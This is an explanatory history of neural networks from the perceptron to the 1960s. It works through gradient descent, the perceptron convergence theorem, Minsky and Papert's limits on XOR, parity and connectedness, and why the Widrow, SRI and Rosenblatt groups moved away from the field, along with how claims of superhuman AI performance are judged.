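# How neural networks advanced from the perceptron to superhuman perception and game play

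## What a neural network is and how its abilities are measured

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths. A programmer writes out the steps an ordinary program follows to get from input to output, but *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes neural networks as "not programmed, but 'trained'". A researcher collects examples of inputs with the outputs they should produce, and a fixed procedure adjusts the connection strengths whenever the network's output is wrong.

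The idea goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of on-off model neurons that could carry out any operation of logic. Machines that adjusted their own connections followed in the late 1950s, but in the 1960s they still could not learn some logic problems with only two inputs. By 2016 a program built around neural networks was beating top professionals at the board game Go.

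### Units, weights and layers

A unit is one artificial neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by the weight of the connection it arrives on, and adds up the results. A positive weight pushes the unit towards switching on, and a negative weight pushes it towards staying off. The simplest kind of unit outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold and 0 otherwise.

With the same wiring, a unit can compute different functions depending on its weights and threshold. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gives the example of a unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. Both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5. The weighted sum is 0 with both inputs off and 1 with one input on, so the unit stays off. With both on, the sum is 2 and the unit outputs 1. The unit therefore computes the logical "and". Lowering the threshold to 0.5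 makes it compute "or", since a single active input is now enough. If the second weight is then changed to −1, the unit switches on only when the first input is on and the second is off.

The threshold can itself become a weight if the unit has an extra input that is always 1. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) point out in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* that the weight on this input, which they call the bias, is equivalent to a threshold of the opposite sign. The "and" unit then has weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5, and it switches on when the total is above zero. This is convenient because one training procedure can then adjust the threshold along with the other weights.

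Most networks arrange their units in layers. The input layer holds the data, for instance one number for the brightness of each dot in an image. The output layer holds the answer, for instance one unit for each of the ten digits. Any layer between the two is a hidden layer. The network computes its layers in order, and each layer after the first takes the outputs of earlier layers as its inputs. The "and" unit could sit in a hidden layer, and a later unit would then receive its output, which shows whether both inputs are on, along with the raw inputs.

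Hidden units are useful because they can compute new features of the data. They are hard to train because nobody specifies what those features should be, whereas the data fix the values of the input units and the researcher knows what the output units should produce.

### Training as the adjustment of weights

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a learning machine from the late 1950s, changed its weights only after a wrong answer. Most later networks use gradient descent, which needs a number for how wrong the output is. A common choice is half the squared difference between the actual and desired output, summed over all output units and examples.

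A unit with one weight is enough to show the method. Suppose the unit has a single input and no threshold, so its output is the weight times the input. If the input is 2 and the desired output is 6, the right weight is 3. The procedure starts from a weight of 1, so the output is 2, which is 4 too low, and the error is half of 4², or 8.

If the weight increases slightly to 1.01, the output rises to 2.02 and the error falls to about 7.92. Around this point, the error falls about eight times as fast as the weight rises, so the slope of the error is −8. Gradient descent moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error, by a small multiple of the slope. With a multiple of 0.1 (the learning rate), the weight goes up by 0.8 to 1.8, and the calculation repeats from there.

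| Steps taken | Weight | Output | Error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 8.00 | −8.00 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 3.60 | 2.88 | −4.80 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 4.56 | 1.04 | −2.88 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 5.14 | 0.37 | −1.73 |

The steps get shorter as the slope flattens, and after ten of them the weight is 2.99. With a learning rate of 0.6 instead of 0.1, the first step would move the weight from 1 to 5.8 and raise the error from 8 to almost 16. Each further step would overshoot by more.

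A real network has thousands or millions of weights, and each has its own slope. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) compares the error across all possible weight settings to a hilly landscape, and training to walking downhill. Working out the slopes from every example before each step would be slow, so researchers usually average them over a small batch of examples, take a step, and go on to the next batch. Each batch gives only a rough estimate of the true slopes, but the step takes little computation.

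Hidden layers create two problems. First, a threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in a weight usually changes nothing, and the slope can't be used to adjust the weight. Networks trained by gradient descent therefore use units whose output varies gradually with the sum. Second, it is difficult to find the slope for a weight that affects the output only through later units. Backpropagation finds it by working backwards from the output.

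### Labelled examples and rewards

In the example above, somebody knew that the answer should be 6. Learning from inputs paired with correct answers is called supervised learning. It suits tasks that people do easily but cannot explain. Barto and Dietterich's *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* describes a program that learns to read printed characters from examples, each of which pairs an image of 8 by 8 dots with one of 95 characters. Few people could write exact rules for telling the characters apart, but anyone who can read can label the images.

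Reinforcement learning is used when no one supplies the correct answers but attempts can be scored. Barto and Dietterich compare it to walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. The indicator shows the signal strength at the caller's current spot, but not where the best spot is or which way to walk, so the caller has to move and check again. After finding a good spot, the caller can remember it and go straight there next time.

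The learner in such a task has to choose its own examples. It must sometimes try actions that may earn less reward than the best one it knows, or it will never find a better one. In a game, a player may also make dozens of moves before winning or losing, and the final result does not show which of them were good.

One can turn any supervised task into a reinforcement task by treating a small error as a large reward, but there is little reason to, because this makes the task harder. Barto and Dietterich see no general way to turn a reinforcement task into a supervised one. The two kinds of task differ in where the training signal comes from, and gradient descent on a network's weights can be used for both.

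### Why only test error counts

A network with enough weights can get every training example right and still do badly on new ones. If the training examples are few or contain mistakes, the training procedure can fit accidental features of those examples along with the pattern that matters, which is called overfitting. Researchers therefore divide their labelled examples into a training set, which they use to adjust the weights, and a test set, which they then use to measure what *Deep learning* describes as the ability to produce "sensible answers on new inputs". The test error is the share of wrong answers on the test set.

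In an early check of this kind, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two invented families, such as who is whose aunt. The network then answered the remaining four correctly. Four questions make a small test, but the network could not have got them right by storing the other 100 facts as separate items.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed that low training error is weak evidence that a network will do well on new pictures. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. They trained one network, with about 1.65 million adjustable numbers, on the true labels. They then trained another of the same design on random labels, so that one cat might be labelled "ship" and another "truck". Both networks learned to match the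 label of every training picture.

The network got 85.75% of the test pictures right after training on true labels, but only 9.78% after training on random labels, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The second network had memorised meaningless labels, which could not be detected from its perfect training score. Training error doesn't help in choosing between designs either. A plainer network with three hidden layers also scored 100% on the truly labelled training pictures, but only 52.39% on the test pictures.

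Researchers still dispute why training on true labels works so well. Classical theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the training procedure chooses from a sufficiently limited set of functions. If a network can fit random labels, its set of functions is too large for this guarantee to apply. According to many newer explanations, training tends to pick a simple solution from the many that fit the training data perfectly. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no theorem connects this sort of simplicity with good performance on new data. If they are right, nobody can yet deduce from theory that a large network will do well on new examples, so each network has to be tested.

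Researchers usually assume that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a low test error on tidy, centred pictures does not guarantee a low error on blurred ones. The test examples must also stay out of training. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends private test sets because a system may already have seen the answers to public ones.

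### What a claim of superhuman performance needs

Test error measures how often a network is wrong, but not whether people would do better. A claim that a system performs at or above human level needs a definite task, a way of scoring it, and a human score. Without these, the claim means little, and *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term.

Comparing a program with people is easiest in competitive games, because the rules decide who has won and a program that defeats the world champion has beaten the strongest available comparison. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) explains that recognition is harder because the "correct" labels usually come from human judgement. When a network disagrees with the label on a blurry photograph, the network may be right. The comparison also requires measuring people's accuracy, but many evaluations measure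 only the machine's.

Even where a human score exists, the comparison can be unfair. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests on which the best systems had beaten the human score in six. On almost all of the tests, people had answered only a sample of the questions that the systems answered, in one case just 100 questions, or about 3% of the test. For another test, the human score came from online workers earning $3.60 an hour, which makes it a poor measure of how well people can read.

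Whether an AI model outscores people can depend on how the test is run. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people and 20 AI models the same questions about the same images. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question, they got 66.9% right, and 13 of the models did better. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and only six models did better. The researchers also checked 101 published reports on tests of this type and found that 52 gave no human score and only one mentioned a time limit for the people it tested.

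Burnell and colleagues propose giving people the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions and tools, and reporting what share of those people the machine outperforms. This sensible standard distinguishes being better than the average adult from being better than the best specialist.

A person who passes a bar exam can probably learn to practise law, because in people the two abilities tend to go together. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* warns against drawing the same conclusion about the language model GPT-4 from its high exam scores. A superhuman result is a score that beats a stated human benchmark on a stated measure, and any wider claim needs separate evidence.

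The tasks that mark the progress of neural networks from the 1960s to 2016 differ in how easily they allow such a comparison:

- **1960s:** logic problems, such as deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on.
- **1989:** reading handwritten digits, with labelled images for training.
- **Early 1990s:** playing backgammon, with training on games of the program against itself.
- **2012:** naming the objects in photographs, with labelled images for training.
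- **2013 to 2015:** playing Atari video games, with the screen image as input and the score as reward.
- **2016:** playing Go, with training on human games and on games of the program against itself.

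## What the perceptron could and could not learn

Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, first described the perceptron in 1957, while trying to explain how brains store memories. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, presented it as the theory of a "hypothetical nervous system". Engineers soon became interested in it as a machine for recognising patterns, and by 1962 Rosenblatt's group had built one that did this. But Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, maintained that the perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition".

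### Three kinds of units

A perceptron has sensory units, association units and response units. The sensory units form a "retina", and each one switches on when enough light falls on it. Each association unit receives signals from some of the sensory units and switches on if their weighted sum reaches a threshold. A response unit adds up the weighted signals from the association units and gives the answer, for instance +1 for a square and −1 for a circle. Training changes only the weights between the association units and the response units.

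In Olazaran's example, each association unit has a threshold of 2 and three connections, two with a weight of +1 and one with a weight of −1. The unit switches on only if the image covers both points with positive weights and misses the point with the negative weight. It therefore tests for a small fragment of an image, which a triangle may contain and a square may not. Rosenblatt usually chose the connections at random because he believed that the brain's fine wiring was largely random, and he wanted to show that a learning machine doesn't need an exact wiring plan.

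His group built the Mark I perceptron at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, in the late 1950s. The machine filled a room. It had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Each association unit could receive up to 40 connections. Small motors set the adjustable weights by turning variable resistors.

The association units are a hidden layer whose fixed features came from random wiring. Training changed only how much each feature counted.

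### The learning rule and what it guarantees

The learning rule leaves the weights alone after a right answer. If the response unit is off and should be on, the rule adds a fixed amount to the weight of every connection that carried a signal. If the unit is on and should be off, the rule subtracts that amount. With outputs of 0 and 1, a single formula covers all three cases:

change in weight = step size × (desired output − actual output) × input

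Suppose a response unit with two inputs and a bias has to learn "or". The weights and the bias start at zero, the step size is 1, and the unit switches on when its total is above zero. The four examples come in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), over and over. The unit makes four mistakes:

| Mistake | Inputs | Total | Output | Desired | New weights | New bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
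| 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The totals for the four examples are now 0, 1, 1 and 2, so every answer is right and the weights stop changing.

Rosenblatt's perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that if some setting of the adjustable weights classifies every training image correctly, the perceptron's learning rule will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections. This holds for any starting weights and any order of images, as long as every image keeps reappearing.

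A shorter proof than Rosenblatt's treats the weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight. By assumption, some arrow of length 1 gets every example right by a margin of at least g. Each correction moves the weights at least g further in the direction of that solution, so after k corrections from zero the weight arrow is at least k × g long. Because corrections happen only after mistakes, when the weights do not already point towards the correction, each one adds at most R² to the arrow's squared length, where R is the length of the longest example. The arrow is therefore at most R × √k long after k corrections. Both limits can hold only if k is at most R²/g². For "or", the weights 2/3 and 2/3 with a bias of −1/3 give a margin of 1/3, and R² is 3, so the rule can make at most 27 corrections, and it made four.

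The bound grows quickly as the margin shrinks, so a finite number of steps can still take a very long time. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969), two critics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out that a machine with finitely many possible settings would also find a solution by trying them all. They thought the useful question was how much faster the rule is than trying every setting.

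The theorem also assumes that a solution exists. Rosenblatt proved that a perceptron can always be designed to have one, by including an association unit for every possible image. Each unit switches on only for its own image, and its outgoing weight is +1 or −1 depending on the image's class. A retina of 400 on-off points has about 10¹²⁰ possible images, so Rosenblatt called this design "clearly uneconomical and of little practical interest". He also proved that if there are more images than association units, at least one way of sorting the images into two classes has no solution. The Mark I had 512 association units, so it could not learn every way of sorting 513 images into two classes.

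### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

Without association units, the response unit has only the raw inputs to work with, and a solution can be missing with just two of them. Exclusive-or is the function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Suppose a unit with weights a and b and threshold t computed it, switching on when its weighted sum is above t. The four possible inputs give four conditions:

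- With both inputs off, the unit must stay off, so 0 ≤ t.
- With only the first on, it must switch on, so a > t.
- With only the second on, it must switch on, so b > t.
- With both on, it must stay off, so a + b ≤ t.

Adding the two middle conditions gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t. This contradicts the last condition, so no such weights exist.

The four inputs can also be drawn as the corners of a square. A single unit divides the plane with a straight line, and no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The two classes in exclusive-or are therefore not linearly separable, which means that no single weighted sum and threshold can distinguish them.

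The learning rule never stops changing the weights on this problem. From the same starting point as in the "or" example, the unit gets all four examples wrong in the third round and ends the round with the same weights and bias it had at the start (−1, 0 and 1). Every later round repeats the third.

One association unit is enough for a perceptron to compute "exclusive or". If that unit computes "and", the response unit can weight each raw input by 1 and the "and" signal by −2. The total is then 0 with both inputs off, 1 with either one on, and 0 with both on.

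### The limits Rosenblatt listed in 1962

Rosenblatt ended his account of three-layer perceptrons by listing five deficiencies. They could need too many units and too much training, and they depended too heavily on someone to say which answers were wrong. They also generalised poorly to new images and could not separate a complex scene into its parts. He attributed the excessive size mainly to this inability to separate parts, and the long training to the poor generalisation.

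The perceptron generalises poorly because of its learning rule. Training on an image changes the weights of the association units that respond to it, so it affects another image only through the units that respond to both. Rosenblatt showed that the total for a new image is a sum over the training images, with each counted in proportion to the share of association units it has in common with the new one. A perceptron therefore recognises a shape by how much it overlaps with shapes from training.

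A perceptron needs training on a shape in every position. Suppose it has learned to tell squares from circles in the upper half of its retina, and a square then appears in the lower half, where it overlaps none of the earlier shapes. Because the association units have scattered connections, some respond to both the new square and an earlier shape, but the new square shares about as many units with the old circles as with the old squares. If the squares and circles had the same area and the same amount of training, the effects of training on each cancel out, and the perceptron cannot classify the new square.

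The perceptron had the same problem with games. Rosenblatt wrote that a perceptron of this kind could learn checkers only if someone taught it a response to every conceivable situation, whereas an animal or person could learn the rules and skip most of the training.

He illustrated the trouble with parts using the task of adding a million digits. A perceptron that takes in the digits as one pattern must be able to represent all 10^1,000,000 possible sequences. A machine that reads one digit at a time and keeps a running total needs only about 100 million states.

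In vision, the corresponding difficulty is the figure-ground problem, or how to pick out an object from its background. People can pick out an unfamiliar object in an unfamiliar room, but a perceptron receives a new image whenever a familiar object appears against a new background. Rosenblatt thought people rely most on motion, and he described a film of talcum powder scattered on two glass plates, one behind the other. Viewers see two surfaces only once the plates move differently. He suggested that connections running back from the response units could help with moving objects, but considered the general problem "one of the most severe challenges to all theories of brain mechanisms".

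He expected extra layers to help with the other deficiencies. In one four-layer design, an arrangement of fixed connections carried a response over from a shape in one position to the same shape elsewhere. He also tried to train the association units themselves, with a method he called "back-propagating error correction". When a response was wrong, the method picked association units at random, with higher odds for those that had contributed to the error, and adjusted their incoming weights to switch them off. It switched other units on in the same way.

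In computer simulations with 20 association units, each with 50 connections, changing the units' incoming weights helped the perceptron tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. But if these weights changed too readily, learning became unstable, because the features shifted while the response unit was still adjusting to them. Rosenblatt saw no simple way to identify which of the incoming connections should change.

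### How Minsky and Papert measured difficulty

The convergence theorem can be used to determine what a perceptron can learn only if we already know what it can compute. Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, found nothing about what perceptrons can compute in the large literature on them, and set out to fill this gap. They treated a perceptron as a weighted vote. Each of a set of partial functions, which correspond to the association units, outputs yes or no about the image, and the perceptron outputs yes if the weighted sum is above a threshold.

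Minsky and Papert limited how many points of the retina each partial function may depend on, because an unrestricted partial function could compute the desired answer by itself, leaving nothing to prove. The order of a perceptron is the largest number of points that any of its partial functions depends on. The order of a property is the lowest order of any perceptron that computes it.

| Property of the image | Order |
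|---|---|
| More than 50 points are on | 1 |
| Exactly 50 points are on | 2 |
| Exactly one of two given points is on | 2 |
| The figure is solid and convex (has no dents or holes) | at most 3 |
| The figure is the outline of a complete circle | at most 4 |
| An odd number of the retina's n points are on | n |
| The figure is connected (all in one piece) | grows without limit as the retina grows |

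A perceptron can check whether a figure is convex by examining three points at a time, although convexity seems to depend on the whole figure. If two points belong to the figure but the point midway between them does not, the figure has a dent or a hole. The perceptron checks every pair of points this way and rejects the figure if any midpoint is missing.

However, combining two low-order predicates can produce a high-order one. If the retina is divided into regions A, B and C, "more points are on in A than in C" has order 1, and so does "more points are on in B than in C". Minsky and Papert proved that when the two are joined by "and", the order of the result grows without limit as the regions grow.

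### Parity needs a unit connected to every input

Parity is the question of whether an odd number of points are on. With two points, it is the same as exclusive-or. Parity's order equals the number of points, n, which can be proved in four steps.

First, any partial function can be written as a weighted sum of masks. A mask is a partial function that is 1 exactly when all the points in a chosen set are on. For instance, "x is on and y is off" equals the mask for x minus the mask for x and y together. The masks use only points that the original function used, so the order does not rise.

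Second, all masks of the same size can have the same weight. Rearranging the points of an image does not change how many are on, so a perceptron that computes parity still gives the right answer after any rearrangement. Averaging its weights over all rearrangements keeps every total on the right side of the threshold and gives masks of the same size equal weights.

Third, the total now depends only on m, the number of points that are on. The number of masks that equal 1 is m for size one, m(m − 1)/2 for size two, and in general a polynomial in m of degree j for size j. If no mask has more than K points, the total is a polynomial in m of degree at most K.

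Fourth, this polynomial must be below the threshold when m is 0, above it when m is 1, below it when m is 2, and so on up to n. It must therefore cross the threshold at least n times, and a polynomial of degree K can cross at most K times. So K is at least n, and some partial function must depend on every point of the retina.

The exclusive-or solution with weights of 1, 1 and −2 fits this pattern. Its total is 2m − m², which is 0, 1 and 0 as m goes from 0 to 2. A straight line cannot rise and then fall, so a perceptron of order 1 fails.

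A perceptron is impractical for telling whether an image has an odd or even number of points on, even if it has all the masks it needs. Minsky and Papert required a small safety margin, with totals above 2 for odd images and below 0 for even ones. They showed that the weight on the largest mask must then exceed 2ⁿ for an image of n points, which is more than a million for 20 points. A learning rule that changes a weight by 1 at a time would have to correct its answer for the all-on image over a million times to reach that weight.

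### Connectedness

Perceptrons have a similar limit in recognizing connectedness, which means that a figure is all in one piece. Minsky and Papert first considered perceptrons in which each partial function depends only on points within a small circle, and proved that none of them can tell whether a figure is connected.

Their argument compares four figures, each of which can be drawn with three long horizontal lines, one above another, and two short strokes. One stroke joins the middle line to the top or bottom line at the left end, and the other does the same at the right end. If both strokes go up or both go down, one line is left unconnected and the figure is in two pieces. If one goes up and the other down, the figure is in one piece.

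When both strokes are up, the figure is disconnected, so the total must not exceed the threshold. Moving only the left stroke down connects the figure, so the total must rise above the threshold. That rise must come entirely from partial functions near the left end, since no circle reaches both ends. Similarly, moving only the right stroke down must raise the total through partial functions near the right end. When both strokes move down, both rises add to the original total, pushing it above the threshold. The perceptron then classifies the figure as connected, although it is in two pieces. This is the exclusive-or problem again, with the two strokes as inputs.

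The limit remains even when partial functions can take their points from anywhere on the retina. In their 1967 proof, Minsky and Papert fill every second row of a grid, so the figure is connected only if each row in between has at least one filled square. To recognize connected figures on a grid of 21 rows with 400 squares each, a perceptron needs some partial function that depends on at least ten squares, and larger grids require more. For a retina of 100 by 100 points, their 1969 book gives the requirement as "many hundreds" of points per partial function.

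A step-by-step program handles the same task easily. It starts at one filled square, marks its filled neighbours, then theirs, and so on, and finally checks whether any filled square remains unmarked. A perceptron cannot work this way because it computes all its partial functions independently. Minsky and Papert were interested in this contrast because they wanted a theory of which computations can be split into parts that run at the same time.

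### What the theorems did not rule out

The proof that a perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or applies to a single unit connected directly to the inputs. It is often retold as a proof about all neural networks, and many people blame Minsky and Papert's 1969 book for the decline of research on them. Rosenblatt's perceptrons had association units between the inputs and the output unit, and in 1962 he left readers to check that a machine without them could not handle every classification. Researchers had also known since McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 work that networks of threshold units can carry out any operation of logic. In 1967, Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron with all possible masks can compute any yes-or-no function of its inputs.

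A network with one hidden layer can also compute the parity of n inputs. One such network has n hidden units, each connected to every input. The first switches on when at least one input is on, the second when at least two are on, and so on. The output unit gives them weights of +1, −1, +1, −1 in turn, so its total is 1 when an odd number of inputs are on and 0 when an even number are. This follows from a formula in the 1967 paper. It is consistent with the parity theorem, because every hidden unit depends on all the inputs, and it doesn't need enormous weights. However, a person has to choose the hidden weights, and Rosenblatt's learning rule could not find them.

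Minsky and Papert wrote in *Perceptrons* that "there is little to say about all perceptrons in general", so they studied restricted families. They did not oppose learning machines, and they expected a perceptron to learn well if its partial functions suited the task. On a task of high order, they expected little from a general-purpose perceptron with random partial functions. In their view, hundreds of experiments had shown that perceptrons did well on very simple problems but quickly got worse as the problems got harder, and that making the machines bigger usually did not help much.

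H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, objected that Minsky and Papert's book used the name "perceptron" for only a small part of the class Rosenblatt had described. *Minsky & Papert’s “Perceptrons”* (2017) quotes a passage in which he called the title "seriously misleading to the naive reader" but praised their "mathematical virtuosity". He was right about the name, since Rosenblatt's 1962 book also covers perceptrons with several layers of association units, with connections within a layer, and with backward connections. Minsky and Papert's theorems on order do not settle what all of these can do.

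Real hardware had this restriction. An association unit in the Mark I could receive at most 40 connections from a retina of 400 points, so the parity theorem applies to that machine as built. The machine could not have determined whether an odd number of its sensors were on, however its adjustable weights were set.

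## Why most researchers left neural networks in the 1960s

A network with two layers of trained weights could have learned exclusive-or and many other things the perceptron could not, and researchers knew this early. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins called extra layers the most attractive way forward, but added that nobody had found a general rule for training them. Three American groups looked for one without success: Rosenblatt's at Cornell, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University, and Charles Rosen's at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park. By about 1966, two of the groups had moved to other work and the third was running short of money. Much of what we know about their reasons comes from Olazaran, who interviewed several of the people involved.

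### The missing rule for hidden units

Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff came close to the missing method in 1960. Their Adaline, short for "adaptive linear neuron", was a single unit with an output of +1 or −1. Rosenblatt's rule compares the desired answer with the unit's final output. Widrow and Hoff compared it with the weighted sum, before the threshold turns that sum into +1 or −1:

change in weight = step size × (desired output − weighted sum) × input

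If the desired output is +1 and the sum is 0.4, the error is 0.6. If the sum is −2, the error is 3 and the correction is five times as large. Because the sum varies smoothly with the weights, this rule is a form of gradient descent.

The perceptron learning rule needs a desired value for the unit it trains, and nobody knows the desired value for a hidden unit. One could instead measure how a small change to a hidden unit's weight affects the error at the output, but with threshold units such a change almost always has no effect, so it doesn't show whether to raise or lower the weight.

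Removing the thresholds from the hidden units doesn't help. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so the whole network could then compute no more than a single unit can.

### Widrow's Madalines

Widrow's group first avoided the problem by training only one of two layers. In a Madaline ("many Adalines"), several Adalines receive the same input, and a fixed second layer takes a majority vote of their outputs. Suppose there are five Adalines, the right answer is +1, and three output −1. Changing one of the three is enough to correct the majority, so the procedure picks the one whose sum is closest to the desired output and adjusts its weights with the Widrow–Hoff rule. William Ridgway, a doctoral student in the group, found in 1962 that this usually led to a solution if the machine had one. The largest Madaline had 1,000 adjustable weights, each a small resistor that the machine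 altered by electroplating.

This worked because the designers knew how the votes would combine. If the second layer could also change, there were many ways to correct a wrong answer and no principle for choosing among them. Widrow tried adjusting as few first-layer units as possible, and changing the second layer only if no combination of first-layer changes gave the right answer. He reported success with a network of three Adalines feeding a fourth, but the group never found a generally reliable rule. Widrow told Olazaran that this failure was his main reason for stopping.

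Widrow recalled that the turning point came when Hoff left for Intel in "about 1965 or 1966". Intel was founded in 1968, so he must have misremembered either the year or the event. The group's 1967 paper on adaptive antennas is better evidence that the change came in the mid-1960s.

The antennas used the same learning rule. Each contained, in effect, one Adaline without its threshold, and learned to become less sensitive in the direction of an interfering signal. Engineers at Bell Laboratories put similar adaptive filters into modems and used them to cancel echoes on long-distance telephone lines. Widrow's group had left neural networks but kept its best idea, the learning rule. It later renamed the Adaline an "adaptive linear element" because neurons were out of fashion.

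### MINOS at the Stanford Research Institute

The SRI project began in about 1959, when Rosenblatt visited looking for engineers who could make adjustable weights smaller and cheaper than his motor-driven ones. Rosen and his colleague Ted Brain took up the problem, and from 1960 the US Army paid for a large project to build a machine called MINOS.

In MINOS, 100 lenses made 100 copies of an image. Each copy passed through its own photographic mask to a light sensor, which switched on if enough light came through. The 100 signals went to 66 threshold units through 6,600 adjustable weights stored in magnetic cores. The units voted in groups of eleven, and each group determined one output.

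The masks served the same function as Rosenblatt's association units, but the SRI group chose them deliberately. Neurophysiologists had recently found that early stages of a cat's visual system pick out features such as lines, and Rosen's team wanted its machine to do the same. A later version had 1,024 lenses, enough to repeat each mask about ten times in different positions and at different angles. A signal switched on if any mask in its group matched. The machine could therefore tolerate some shifting and rotation of shapes, but this ability came from its designers rather than from training.

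In one experiment, the group trained MINOS on 75 slides of military map symbols, five versions of each of 15 symbols. After 75 passes through the slides, it was still making about five errors per pass when a projector fault ended the training. The group used no new slides, so the experiment doesn't show how well MINOS would classify slides it had not seen. Olazaran found the published reports too incomplete to judge how well the machine worked.

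Only one layer of MINOS could learn. The obvious improvement was to give some units more votes than others and to train the votes too. Nils Nilsson, the group's main theorist, wrote in 1965 that nobody knew an efficient way to set the votes and the earlier weights together. He worked on the problem but later said he "was not able to make very much progress".

The army contract ended in January 1966. By then the group was moving to symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols that stand for objects, facts or plans. It hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, who taught the others LISP, the field's main programming language. The group's next project was Shakey, a mobile robot that planned its way around a room full of large blocks.

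### Rosenblatt and Tobermory

Rosenblatt stayed in the field and kept building perceptrons at Cornell. In 1962 he had published a list of fifteen open problems, including how to efficiently train the connections before the last layer. His last perceptron was Tobermory, named after a talking cat in a short story by Saki. Richard O'Brien, who headed Cornell's biology division, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt wanted it to see, hear and speak. For example, it would combine the sight of a mouse running across the room with its squeak and say what it was.

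The equipment filled a large room, but it did not solve the training problem. In 1970, Rosenblatt's former colleague H. D. Block defended perceptrons but conceded that work on those with an additional layer "has been difficult" and that the mathematics for analysing them was not yet available. By then Rosenblatt had also taken up other subjects, including experiments on transferring memories between rats and a method for detecting planets around other stars. He died in a boating accident in July 1971, on his 43rd birthday.

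### The quarrel with Minsky

Rosenblatt and Minsky had been classmates at the Bronx High School of Science. Their public quarrel grew out of the perceptron's first publicity. In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research, which funded the project, presented it to reporters in Washington. *The New York Times* wrote that the Navy expected a machine that could walk, talk, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". The demonstration was a computer simulation that learned to classify squares as being on the left or right of its field of view, with 97% accuracy. This task is easy for a perceptron because squares on the same side tend to overlap. Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", though he had made large claims himself.

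Minsky and Rosenblatt argued at conferences in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and other researchers remembered their debates as a spectator sport. In a 1961 survey of AI, Minsky wrote that networks with random connections could probably never learn to recognise figures made of two separate parts. When Papert came to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1963, he and Minsky decided to work out exactly what perceptrons could not do.

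Minsky and Papert were motivated partly by concern about how research money was spent. Minsky told Olazaran that network researchers were seeking funds for bigger machines although the existing ones "didn't seem to be going anywhere". Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted to "some hostility in the energy behind the research", and said that he and Minsky had thought misguided applications were wasting funds.

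### Which explanation fits the dates?

Widrow and the SRI group had left neural networks about three years before this work led to the 1969 book *Perceptrons*, so the book cannot have driven them out, although people usually blame it. Widrow thought its results "pretty much irrelevant" because his own networks were more complicated than the ones it analysed, though he had not found a good way to train those either. AI research also continued after the book, including work on Shakey, although an essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) repeats the common view that *Perceptrons* led to "a decade-and-a-half absence of AI research".

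*Perceptrons* probably did more to discourage newcomers. It proved little about networks with several trained layers, but offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension [to such networks] is sterile" and invited others to confirm or refute this. Minsky said in 1981 that the book had stopped papers on perceptrons. He thought he and Seymour Papert had spent a year too long on it and solved all the easy problems, leaving nothing for students to do.

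Minsky's earlier talks and papers are a more likely cause, since they came before researchers left. Rosen recalled that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business", and Richard Duda, another member of the SRI group, said that Minsky had been a consultant there. Olazaran thinks it likely that Minsky influenced the group's change of direction. But these researchers already knew most of the problems he raised. Hawkins had used exclusive-or to explain the limits of a single layer in 1961, in the same journal volume as Minsky's survey. Minsky's talks may have damaged the field's reputation with sponsors more than they changed the minds of the people building the machines.

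Sponsors favoured symbolic AI. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the US Department of Defense, supplied about three quarters of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964, and most of its money went to symbolic AI at MIT, Stanford and the Carnegie Institute of Technology. These centres also had computers, while the SRI group did not get one for its simulations until June 1964, near the end of the MINOS project. *Computers and Thought* (1963), the main anthology of early AI research, left out neural networks, and its editors wrote that progress in that area was "barely discernible". Michael Arbib, who worked on neural networks, later confirmed the omission.

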